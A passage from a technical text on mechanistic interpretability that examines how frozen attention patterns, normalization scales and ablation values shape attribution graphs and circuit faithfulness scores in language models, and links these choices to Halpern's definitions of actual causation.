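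Constrained patching computes in advance what each MLP in a given range of layers would output if only the chosen feature changed, then holds the MLPs at those values. After the last layer in the range, the MLPs respond freely. If the range is layers 1 to 5, a feature at layer 3 can react to the change, but its reaction can't alter the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5.

The choice of what to freeze also affects what the test can establish. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is also frozen, because the experiment then repeats the calculation that produced the edge. If the range ends at the layer where the target feature reads, agreement is guaranteed. The test is informative about effects further downstream. If a graph shows feature A activating B, and B activating C, inhibiting A will reduce B almost automatically but might not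 reduce C.

They measured this agreement on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, holding MLPs fixed for a range of three layers, and recorded the change in each later feature as a fraction of its original activation. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features through all the paths between them. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse. The comparison ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly predicts if one feature promotes or suppresses another.

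A second test applied the same change to the original model and the replacement model, then compared how their internal states shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Both measures got worse with each further layer, and the sizes of the shifts diverged much more than their directions. The graph's predictions are therefore fairly accurate for the next few layers and much less accurate for effects many layers away.

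Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization scales cause the errors in size. A small example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a perturbation changes the residual stream from (10, 0) to (10, 10). If we keep dividing by the original length of 10, the normalized stream shifts by (0, 1). If we divide by the new length of about 14.1, it shifts by about (−0.29, 0.71). The two shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.92, but the second is 77% as long as the first. Freezing the scale removes this damping, and the excess can build up from layer to layer.

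The same tests couldn't have revealed a problem with frozen attention, because Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns at their original values in their perturbation experiments. For the second test, they say they did this in both models. If a perturbation would normally have changed where a head attends, that effect would not have appeared in either model. The 0.72 and the 0.8 are therefore evidence about the transcoder and about multi-step effects with attention held fixed, but they don't estimate how well a graph predicts the effect of changing a feature when the whole model can respond. The comparison of next-token predictions did let the attention patterns change, but it involved no interventions, so it didn't test the edges.

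### Features that were inactive

The graph also leaves out features that were inactive in the original run. For instance, Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for declining to answer. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, it matters that the declining features are off, but a graph of active features doesn't show them. In a joint report from five organisations that reproduced or extended the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a general gap, since the graphs explain why a model did something but not why it didn't do something else.

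Inactive features can also behave like backup heads and switch on when another feature is removed.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens, using sparse autoencoders. These are similar to transcoders, but they describe a layer's activations instead of imitating its MLP. In the autoencoders Li mainly studied, only a fixed number of features can be active on each token, such as the 16 highest-scoring out of 32,768. Zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and layer. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change.

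Li then reselected the graph's active features after each intervention. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, the median error in the predicted feature activations fell from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. But when Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model, the graph with the frozen selection better predicted the change in the model's preference between verb forms. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the model's activations than actually occurred.

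Much of the switching may therefore come from the autoencoder's threshold, which makes a feature jump from zero to a substantial value when its score barely changes. With autoencoders that have no such jump, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change. Ameisen and colleagues' features do jump at a threshold, but Li didn't measure features of that type. So a feature that switches on after an ablation is weaker evidence of a backup than a head that does so, because the head is part of the original model.

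### Explaining attention through pairs of features

Four months after the first paper, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of the attention patterns. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that is reading (the query side) and one from the position it might read from (the key side). If each vector is a sum of features, we can multiply out the product:

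score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W · gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of a query-side and a key-side feature, fᵢ and gⱼ are their directions, and W is a fixed matrix for the head. Each term is one pair's contribution to the score, and the terms sum exactly to the score. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already traced how individual features help form an important attention pattern. Kamath and colleagues connect such explanations to the edges of a graph.

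To do so, they need to know which heads carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders, because the number of head-to-head paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. So they switched to sparse autoencoders at every layer, which makes each edge cross only one layer and split into a separate contribution from each head. The drawback is that the effects passing through MLPs are no longer linear.

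For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found a small set of heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the sentence. These heads' attention scores come partly from a general preference for names and partly from a match between features for the names of aunts and uncles on the query and key sides. Earlier heads had copied the information about "Aunt" onto "Sally". When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of the heads that carry "Sally", and from nothing else, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. This experiment let the attention patterns change, so it tests the step that the earlier validation had held fixed.

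For the multiple-choice question, the important heads generally attend to features that mark a correct answer, and more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer, which supports the mechanism Ameisen and colleagues had guessed. How the model recognises 1945 as correct is only partly clear, because error terms obscure some of the inputs to those features.

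The method also showed, unexpectedly, that when the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" if the colour fits and others attend to it if the colour doesn't. The two groups pass on different information. The model doesn't seem to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention would show similar "banana" features feeding both answers, but not what made the answers differ.

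To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later one starts. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. Those frozen patterns are a witness in the ordinary sense, like Billy's miss or the name movers' backups. Freezing attention patterns hid the cue in the first graph, but here it made it easier to show that a group of heads was a cause.

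The pairs explain the score of a single position, but the softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all positions. A feature that raises every position's score by 2 leaves the attention weights unchanged, yet it would appear as a large contribution to each score. Kamath and colleagues calculate the contributions for every position, but a person has to look through them to find out why the head did not attend elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced the extension on openly available models.

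Some researchers change the model or replace its attention layers to make it easier to identify the heads behind each edge of an attribution graph. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 until only 0.22% of its attention connections were active, with almost no loss in its ability to predict text. Far fewer heads then share each edge, which makes identifying them practical. But the explanation applies to the fine-tuned model, which may produce an answer differently from the original. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) instead trains a sparse replacement for the attention layers, and recovers the induction mechanism in a two-layer model.

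### Treating an attention decision as the outcome

A more direct way to explain an attention pattern is to make it the outcome φ. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with ACC++, a method that takes one head attending from one token to another and looks for the information that made it do so.

ACC++ splits what an attention head reads by the earlier component that wrote it and by direction. The directions come from the head's query–key matrix and are the channels through which the head can receive information. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them one by one, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold τ. It then repeats the search on the heads that wrote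 the removed signals. The search uses stored activations from a single run and needs no second prompt or trained replacement.

In the definition's terms, the outcome is that the attention weight is at least τ, the candidate cause is a set of signals, and each signal's alternative value is zero. Removing the signals changes only what this head reads, and everything else keeps its actual value. This is close to AC2(aᵐ) in a model with edges as variables. The method doesn't check minimality. If the second signal it removes would have been enough by itself, the first still stays in the set, so some sets may contain unnecessary signals that AC3 would exclude.

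Recalculating the softmax accounts for the competition between positions. An earlier version of the method replaced the softmax with a linear substitute and included many components that the new version can leave out while still explaining each attention decision. For the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 small, the average circuit shrank from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 components and 154 connections. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, the number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215.

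The results also show why explanations of single prompts are useful. GPT-2's name mover head 9.9 attends to the correct name whichever name comes first, but the cause depends on the order. If the correct name is second, as in the sentence about John and Mary, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 responds to that mark. If the correct name is first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. An average over both kinds of sentence would identify the head but mix up the two causes of its behaviour.

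A language model writes these descriptions from examples of each signal. In a statistical test of whether the descriptions fit, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% of those in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also stops at MLPs, because it doesn't trace what made an MLP write a signal. Anthropic's first graphs, by contrast, trace features through the MLPs but don't trace the causes of attention.

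### Constant attention weights and leaving words out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that a method that ignores changes in attention patterns can still predict the effects of real removals reasonably well, which is surprising if attention patterns matter this much. The paper studied two ways of dividing a model's output score among the words of its input. One treats attention weights as constants and gives all the credit to the content that the heads copy. The other, AttnLRP, gives half the credit to the weights and traces it back through the softmax. The paper compared both with leave-one-out scores, obtained by masking each word and running the model again with nothing held fixed.

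On short film reviews, scores computed with attention weights held constant had an average correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out scores, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the improvement came from holding the weights constant in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in earlier layers.

Changes in attention may still matter despite this result. AttnLRP estimates their effect from a linear approximation to the softmax around the original run, which may be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a whole word. The approximation can also be nearly flat where the head's output does depend on the scores, much like the gradients that Edin and colleagues corrected. The study suggests that a poor estimate of the attention effect can be worse than none. A correlation of 0.26 is also low enough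 that both methods could be missing substantial effects. The experiments used BERT, an older model that classifies text, and didn't involve attribution graphs, so they support freezing attention in those graphs only indirectly.

### Dividing the problem in two

Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing attention patterns as the first half of a two-step strategy that goes back to Elhage and colleagues. The first step is to explain what the model does given its attention patterns, and the second is to explain the patterns, so on this view a graph with frozen attention is incomplete rather than wrong.

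The toy head with Y = p × s shows when the strategy works. In a clean run, the weight p is 0.9 and the content s is 1, while in a corrupted run they are 0.1 and 0.

| Starting run | Change in Y from changing s alone | From changing p alone | From changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Y = 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Corrupted, Y = 0 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.9 |

The head behaves like an AND gate, so we can find half of the explanation in each step if we start from the clean run, but not much in either if we start from the corrupted one. The two clean-run effects add up to much more than the total effect, so we can't read them as shares of it. Attribution graphs describe how the model produced its actual output, which corresponds to the first row, so the strategy suits them better than it would suit a denoising experiment.

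It works less well when the same feature supports "Mary" through the content it supplies but also draws a later head's attention away from that name. The two effects can cancel, as with the antidote that prompts the poisoning. The first graph shows only the support, and studies often publish only that graph.

Many later tools still stop after the first step. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes circuit tracing with fixed attention patterns and normalization scales as the standard procedure. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to an image-generating model, also treats attention as constant and leaves the separate, harder problem of what causes the patterns to future work. A graph of this kind can support the claim that, given the attention patterns, the "Sally" features caused the answer. To claim that some other feature had no effect, a researcher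 would have to change that feature and let the attention patterns change in response.

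## How circuit faithfulness scores change with the frozen values

After tracing a behaviour to a circuit, researchers usually score how well the circuit accounts for it with a single number. They let the circuit run normally, ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This involves far more freezing than testing one head. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the sentence about John and Mary contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, so a researcher must choose values for the other 118.

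Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference. Write m(M) for the full model, m(C) for the model with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(∅) for the model with everything ablated. The usual score, in the form that Arora and colleagues use, is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A score of 1, or 100%, means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, m(C) / m(M), without the baseline.

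Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 and the circuit's is 2.8. The simpler score divides the circuit's difference by the model's, which gives 80%. The usual score first subtracts a baseline from both, the logit difference when everything is ablated. If the baseline is 0.5, the score is 2.3 / 3, or 77%. If the replacement values come from a prompt whose right answer is "John", the baseline might be −3.5, and the score would be 6.3 / 7, or 90%. The frozen values therefore affect the score through the baseline even when the circuit's output stays the same.

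### What a high score leaves open

In the terms of the original Halpern–Pearl definition, the circuit is Z, everything else is W, and the replacement values are w. The faithfulness test measures whether the outcome still occurs when W is set to w. This resembles the sufficiency check, AC2(b), when no variable in Z is reset to its actual value. The necessity condition, AC2(a), requires the outcome to disappear when the candidate cause changes, but the faithfulness test never deliberately changes anything in the circuit.

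A high score doesn't guarantee that any component of the circuit is an actual cause. Adding an idle head to a circuit that scores 100% leaves the score unchanged, and the entire model also scores 100%. Even a circuit with no unnecessary components can consist of something that did nothing in the clean run. In the small network with a backup, for example, B did nothing in the clean run but reproduces the output alone once A is removed.

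The modified definition freezes components only at their actual values, so any circuit would score 100% on a faithfulness test, including a single head picked at random. The test can distinguish between circuits only if it freezes components at non-actual values, and nothing in the clean run determines which values to use.

Researchers have other tests that come closer to necessity. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists two criteria besides faithfulness. A circuit is minimal if ablating its parts noticeably changes the behaviour, and complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and the full model and checking that the two still behave alike. Arora and colleagues instead ablate the circuit, leave everything else live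 and apply the faithfulness formula to what remains, so the ideal completeness score is 0. The completeness score for attribution graphs is an unrelated measure that concerns error terms.

If ablating the circuit removes the outcome, the circuit contains at least one actual cause. Finding which components belong to that cause requires ablating smaller groups of them.

A circuit can fail the completeness test and still contain the cause. Take the network with a backup again:

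A = u, B = max(0, u − A), Y = 2A + 2B

With u = 1, the circuit containing only A is 100% faithful when B is frozen at 0. If we ablate A and leave B live, Y stays at 2, so the completeness score is also 100%, the worst possible result. The circuit also fails Wang and colleagues' version of the test, because removing A from both leaves the circuit at 0 and the full model at 2. By both tests, the circuit should include B. But A is the actual cause of Y being at least 1, and B is only part of the witness. Requiring completeness is reasonable for predicting what the model will do after damage, but too strict for identifying what produced one answer.

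### Six choices behind one score

In their 2024 study, Miller and colleagues identified six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit by ablation. Each corresponds to something in the causal definitions:

| Choice | Options | What it settles in the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons or features | What the variables are |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Whether each reader of an output gets its own copy |
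| Value | Zero, mean, resampled or noise | The values w |
| Token positions | All positions, or those the circuit specifies | Which variables belong to W |
| Direction | Damage the clean run, or restore the corrupted run | Which run counts as actual |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | With the direction, whether the test is of sufficiency or necessity |

Nodes here are components such as heads, and edges are the connections between them.

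A researcher can test a circuit's sufficiency by running the clean prompt and ablating everything outside the circuit, or by running the corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's clean activations. Miller and colleagues point out that restoring activations lets the clean signal travel along connections outside the circuit, since components that aren't in the circuit can receive the restored activations. Ablating all the connections outside the circuit prevents this.

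A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two made the same choices. Researchers also have to choose how to measure behaviour, which can be by logit difference, probability, the proportion of correct answers or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

### Rescoring the circuit for John and Mary

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. They ablated heads at the token positions that the circuit doesn't specify, and set them to averages over about seven three-name sentences per template. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

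| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablating edges instead of heads | Much higher |
| Resampled values instead of means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads |
| Ablating at every token position instead of using those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Averaging over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Calculating a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

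Ablating edges at specified positions gave a median score well above 100%. A circuit scores above 100% if its logit difference is larger than the full model's, which can happen when the ablated connections normally reduce the difference. Miller and colleagues found this especially worrying because this version of the test best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who had described their circuit in terms of edges and positions.

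The faithfulness score can depend on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 5 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 4 and 2. Both average 3, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Dividing first gives scores of 80% and 200%, which average 140%. A prompt where the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2 would score 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

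Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the variation isn't limited to a few outliers. Scores were consistently higher when the correct name came second, as in the sentence about John and Mary. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, which seriously limits claims about actual causes. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

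The same circuit looks more faithful when the outcome is yes-or-no. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested it with edges and resampled values, and the circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time. A circuit can get the size of the logit difference badly wrong on a prompt without changing which name has the higher logit.

### Why means and resampled values give different scores

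If a network were linear, averaging its outputs over many resampled values would give the same result as using the mean value once. The difference comes from nonlinear steps. Suppose a head a is the whole circuit, a component c lies outside it, and

Y = a × min(2, c)

In the clean run, a is 1 and c is 2, so Y is 2. Ablating a sets it to 0. On the reference prompts, c is 1 as often as it is 3.

| Value given to c | Y | Faithfulness of the circuit |
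|---|---|---|
| Mean (2) | 2 | 100% |
| Resampled (1 or 3) | 1 or 2 | 75% on average |
| Zero | 0 | 0% |

If the outcome is that Y is at least 1.5, c is a but-for cause, because setting c to 1 brings Y below 1.5. Yet the circuit doesn't seem to need c when c is frozen at its mean. A perfect faithfulness score under one choice of frozen values is therefore not enough to rule out the components outside the circuit as causes.

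Resampling can also add misleading information. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With resampled values, accuracy was 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit, because every replacement prompt named an athlete from a different sport and the frozen components therefore promoted a wrong answer. The circuit was meant only to show where the model recalls the sport, so the score doesn't refute that work.

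This explanation doesn't apply directly to the John and Mary example, because its replacement prompts usually contain other names. Promoting a name like "Alice" doesn't directly change either logit in the logit difference.

Mean values don't always produce the higher score, either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which a prompt lists random words, later repeats the first five, and the model has to supply the sixth. On the kind of prompt used to find the circuits, their average accuracy ranged across the models from 42% to 96% with resampled values and from 14% to 68% with means. The search had used resampled values, which may have given them an advantage. The mean values may also be activations that no prompt would produce.

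### Connections that stay live

The copying study also measured how much a score depends on whether nodes or edges are tested. It used the connections shared by the circuits for common words, rare words and several categories in between. Accuracy was between 12% and 62%, depending on the model, when only these connections stayed live, and between 51% and 99% when every outgoing connection from the same components stayed live. In the largest model, the difference was 85 percentage points.

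*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the lenient test as standard in most circuit research and argues that it inflates scores because it includes connections that the search discarded. For John and Mary, testing edges raised the score instead. The two results use different measures. Extra connections can raise or lower a logit difference, and accuracy can't exceed 100%. Both results still suggest that a circuit described as a set of edges needs a test that ablates edges, because otherwise the score is for a larger circuit than the one in the paper.

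The frozen values also affected a more specific causal claim. Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one category of words, for example rare ones, which might suggest that the model processes those words differently. The study added these connections to the shared ones and measured the gain in accuracy, both for that category and for the others. These are the results for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters:

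| Frozen values | Gain for the same category | Gain for other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Mean | 36.1 points | 29.3 points |
| Zero | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |

The connections helped every category about equally with resampled values. The small advantage for their own category was statistically significant in all five models with resampled values, but in none with means. Zero ablation is less informative here because it reduced models of this size and above to near-chance accuracy, so no connection could help much. The study attributes the small advantage to the ablation method rather than to specialised processing. The gap with means is larger in this model, though, so its lack of significance is weaker evidence than a gap near zero would be.

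The study also included a necessity test, in which corrupting a circuit's connections while leaving the rest clean reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the others. These circuits therefore contain causes of the model's correct answers, although the high faithfulness scores could not have established that.

### Small circuits in large models

High scores can also depend on how much of the model the test leaves unfrozen. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness when the researchers set the rest to their means.

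In this experiment, only MLP neurons could be part of the circuit. The attention heads were never ablated, so they could still carry information about the subject to the verb. The result supports the claim that few neurons matter for this choice when attention is working, but it doesn't show that 200 neurons could do the task by themselves.

Arora and colleagues found the neurons with a gradient method that freezes attention patterns, normalization scales and part of each neuron's activation function. But they scored the circuits in the original model, where the patterns and scales could change. This is a better test than repeating the frozen calculation, because a circuit that depended on the frozen quantities staying fixed would have scored badly. Freezing can therefore help find candidates even when the final claim is about the unfrozen model.

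They also compared two ways of ranking the connections between neurons. One estimated total effects, letting other MLP neurons respond, and the other estimated direct effects with those neurons frozen. Ranking by direct effects produced more faithful circuits of the same size, and about 100,000 connections were enough for a score above 80%. We would expect this if the circuit consists of individual connections, since a connection's total effect also includes influence that travels along other connections.

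### Giving everyone the same frozen values

One response to this variation is to agree on a test. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes the tasks, the models and the replacement values. Each prompt comes with counterfactual prompts that differ from it in a chosen way, and everything outside the circuit takes its value from one of these. Mueller and colleagues prefer these values because each is one that some real input produces.

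The benchmark scores a search method instead of a single circuit. The method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The benchmark plots their faithfulness against their size and summarises the curve with two areas. The area under the curve is higher if the circuits do the task well, and the area between the curve and a score of 1 is lower if they behave like the full model. If circuits of every size scored 1.2 because they left out heads that normally reduce the logit difference, the first area would be 1.2, which looks excellent, but the second would be 0.2, where 0 is ideal.

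Mueller and colleagues separate the two measures because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two purposes. The first measure is for finding components that help the model get the right answer, and the second is for explaining everything the model does on the task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition between circuit-finding methods, uses both measures, so the standard has begun to spread.

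A shared test still favours methods that resemble it. Mueller and colleagues ran a fast gradient-based search called edge attribution patching with three kinds of replacement value. They scored the resulting circuits in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary, always using counterfactual values. They also ran each search on a model they had trained to use a known circuit, and measured how well it ranked the true connections above the others:

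| Values used in the search | Distance from the full model in GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Ranking of true connections in the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Constants chosen to do the least damage | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| None (random circuits) | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Searching with counterfactual values gave much higher faithfulness scores in GPT-2 than searching with means, but was slightly worse at finding the true connections in the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues expected the advantage in GPT-2 because the search and the test used the same kind of value. The result on the known circuit suggests that much of the gap in GPT-2 comes from this match. It isn't evidence that means are better, because the known circuit is a single small case and a more accurate gradient method with counterfactual values did best on it, at 0.81.

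Geng and colleagues asked more directly whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size and counted a misranking whenever the one with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence. Four search methods supplied the circuits, for four tasks in ordinary trained models and ten in small models with known mechanisms:

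| Values frozen outside the circuit | Misranked pairs, ordinary models | Misranked pairs, known mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs that differ, so zero ablation was a poor guide in the ordinary models. However, Geng and colleagues also used freezing to decide which circuit was better. They counted how often a circuit gave the model's answer while everything outside it had resampled values. This standard favours resampling, so part of the higher error rate for means and zeros comes from using different values from the standard. The 18% is harder to explain this way, because both the score and the standard used resampled values. It may partly reflect the difference between matching all the model's probabilities and matching its top answer.

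The ordering of the ablation methods also varied by task. Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by swapping connections in and out of the published ones. On the task of completing a date with a later year, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, compared with 4.4% for resampling. On the John and Mary task, mean ablation did worse than zero ablation, misranking 24.7% of pairs compared with 19.5%.

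To test whether the frozen values were responsible, researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the connections outside each circuit to their clean values. They tried up to 50 selections of connections per pair and counted a success only if the same selection also corrected the ranking on new prompts. They succeeded for 96 pairs, and for 60 of those it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the excluded inputs to a single component.

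This experiment resembles the stricter sufficiency check in the updated definition, which requires the outcome to hold even when we impose only part of a contingency. If a circuit loses its advantage when one component gets its normal inputs back, that advantage depended on a small part of the contingency. But a restored connection may also supply information that the circuit can't compute, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. If we restored every connection, all circuits would score perfectly. The corrected rankings show that the frozen values influenced the original rankings, but they don't show that restoring connections is the right way to judge circuits.

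### Stating the frozen values as part of the claim

Alternatively, researchers could choose their own test and include that choice in their claim. Miller and colleagues favour this because they think the ablation partly defines the task. They ask researchers to describe the procedure precisely and decide which task they expect the circuit to perform.

Asiaee turns this into a statistical procedure called certified interventional fidelity. A researcher declares the populations of inputs and interventions in advance, and each run of the model gives one sample of the score. The researcher reports the uncertainty as a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid however often they check it and whenever they stop.

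This protection has a cost. After n runs, a standard interval that assumes nothing about the scores except their range has a half-width of

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With 2,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this is 0.030. The simplest version that allows repeated checking widens it to 0.070. A more elaborate version, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, reduced it to about 0.005 in tests on GPT-2 small.

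Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the task with John and Mary, and the circuits' average recovery was between 96% and 97%. It took 357 runs to establish that the 13-head circuit averaged at least 95%, and no more than 110 to establish that even the three name movers averaged at least 90%.

Asiaee's 96% for three heads and Wang and colleagues' 87% for 26 heads can't be compared directly because they come from different tests. Asiaee restored clean activations in the corrupted run, where restoring late components alone can recover an answer, as with the neuron that predicts "Prize". Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit in the clean run, so their circuit had to compute the name movers' outputs.

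Limiting each score to between 0% and 100% also changes the average. A circuit that scores 150% on half the prompts and 50% on the rest averages 100% without the limit and 75% with it. The limit prevents overshooting on some prompts from cancelling failures on others. But it also gives a circuit that scores 150% on every prompt an average of 100%, even though that circuit doesn't behave like the model.

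A claim about faithfulness should specify the population of interventions used to test it. Asiaee removed half of the 512 neurons in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then compared the smaller network with the original while swapping in activations from other images. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Reporting either figure without its swap rate would mislead readers.

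Under the procedure's reporting checklist, researchers should state the two populations and the score, give a confidence sequence, disclose any sampling aimed at likely failures, and correct for having tried many circuits. Asiaee states that none of this guarantees that the score captures the mechanism. The estimate can be precise even if the frozen values are badly chosen.

A common standard for replacement values seems better for comparing search methods, because researchers who choose their own values can pick ones that suit their method, and stating the choice doesn't make the results comparable. Stating the values seems better for a claim about how a particular model works, because the right values depend on whether the question is why the model chose "Mary" or why it produced a name at all. The two approaches are compatible, since Mueller and colleagues also accept that the counterfactual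 prompts largely define the task.

Both could still leave a circuit tested under only one contingency. Asiaee recommends reporting several populations of interventions, from mild to severe. Means, resampled values and some partial restorations like those Geng and colleagues used would be sensible to include. A circuit that scores well under all of them has passed more of the sufficiency check than one that scores well under only one, though the latter might still support a narrower claim.

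Stated in full, the original result for John and Mary is that the circuit keeps 87% of the model's average logit difference on sentences from 15 templates when heads outside the circuit are set to their averages over about seven three-name sentences per template. The shorter "87% faithful" leaves out the reference sentences, although the figure depends on them and would have been higher if more had been used.

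## Frozen combinations that no input would produce

Freezing even one component can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. In path patching, for example, the head under test takes its value from one prompt while the other heads keep their values from another. Each value comes from a real run, but the combination usually doesn't, because in an ordinary run the later heads' values would change too.

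The modified definition can't avoid these combinations, because freezing a variable makes a difference only when it holds the variable at a value its equation wouldn't give. For example, Billy's well-aimed rock misses even though nothing stops it from hitting.

### A condition on the witness

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, proposed limiting contingencies by how normal they are. A world is an assignment of values to all the variables, and stranger worlds have higher ranks. A contingency counts only if it holds in some world that ranks no higher than the actual one. Halpern considered requiring a strictly lower rank, but then nobody's vote would be a cause of a 6–5 election result if all voting patterns were equally normal.

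Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, replaced the ranks with a comparison that can leave two worlds unranked relative to each other. They add a clause to AC2(a) in the updated definition:

s(X ← x′, W ← w) ⪰ s(actual)

The left side is the world that the witness produces, and ⪰ means "is at least as normal as". The clause reflects a finding by the psychologists Kahneman and Miller that people imagine undoing an event by changing something exceptional into something ordinary, rather than the reverse. "Normal" can refer to what usually happens, to moral and legal rules, or to how a heart or an engine is supposed to work. In the story of the antidote that prompts the poisoning, the witness produces a world with poison in the coffee and no antidote. That world is less normal than what happened, so the antidote isn't a cause.

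Halpern and Hitchcock allow worlds that violate the model's equations, but they assume that variables typically follow their equations unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This assumption creates a problem for the modified definition. The updated definition's witness for Suzy's throw, in which neither person throws, is normal. In the modified definition's only witness, Billy's rock misses, and if we count that as abnormal, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause. Halpern introduced the modified definition in 2015 partly because repairing the older definitions with normality didn't always seem satisfactory.

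On a stricter reading, one broken equation would be enough to make a world abnormal, and nearly every patching experiment would fail the condition. A head's output depends on earlier components, so overwriting it breaks the head's own equation before we freeze anything else. By contrast, Suzy's decision depends only on factors outside the model, so a world in which she doesn't throw breaks no equation.

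### What "normal" could mean for an activation

We could instead ask whether some prompt produces the state. This test is too strict if it requires an exact match. A language model accepts a finite number of prompts, so the states it can reach are isolated points, and almost any edit will miss all of them. The test is also too lenient, because a reachable state might require a prompt of random characters that nobody would write.

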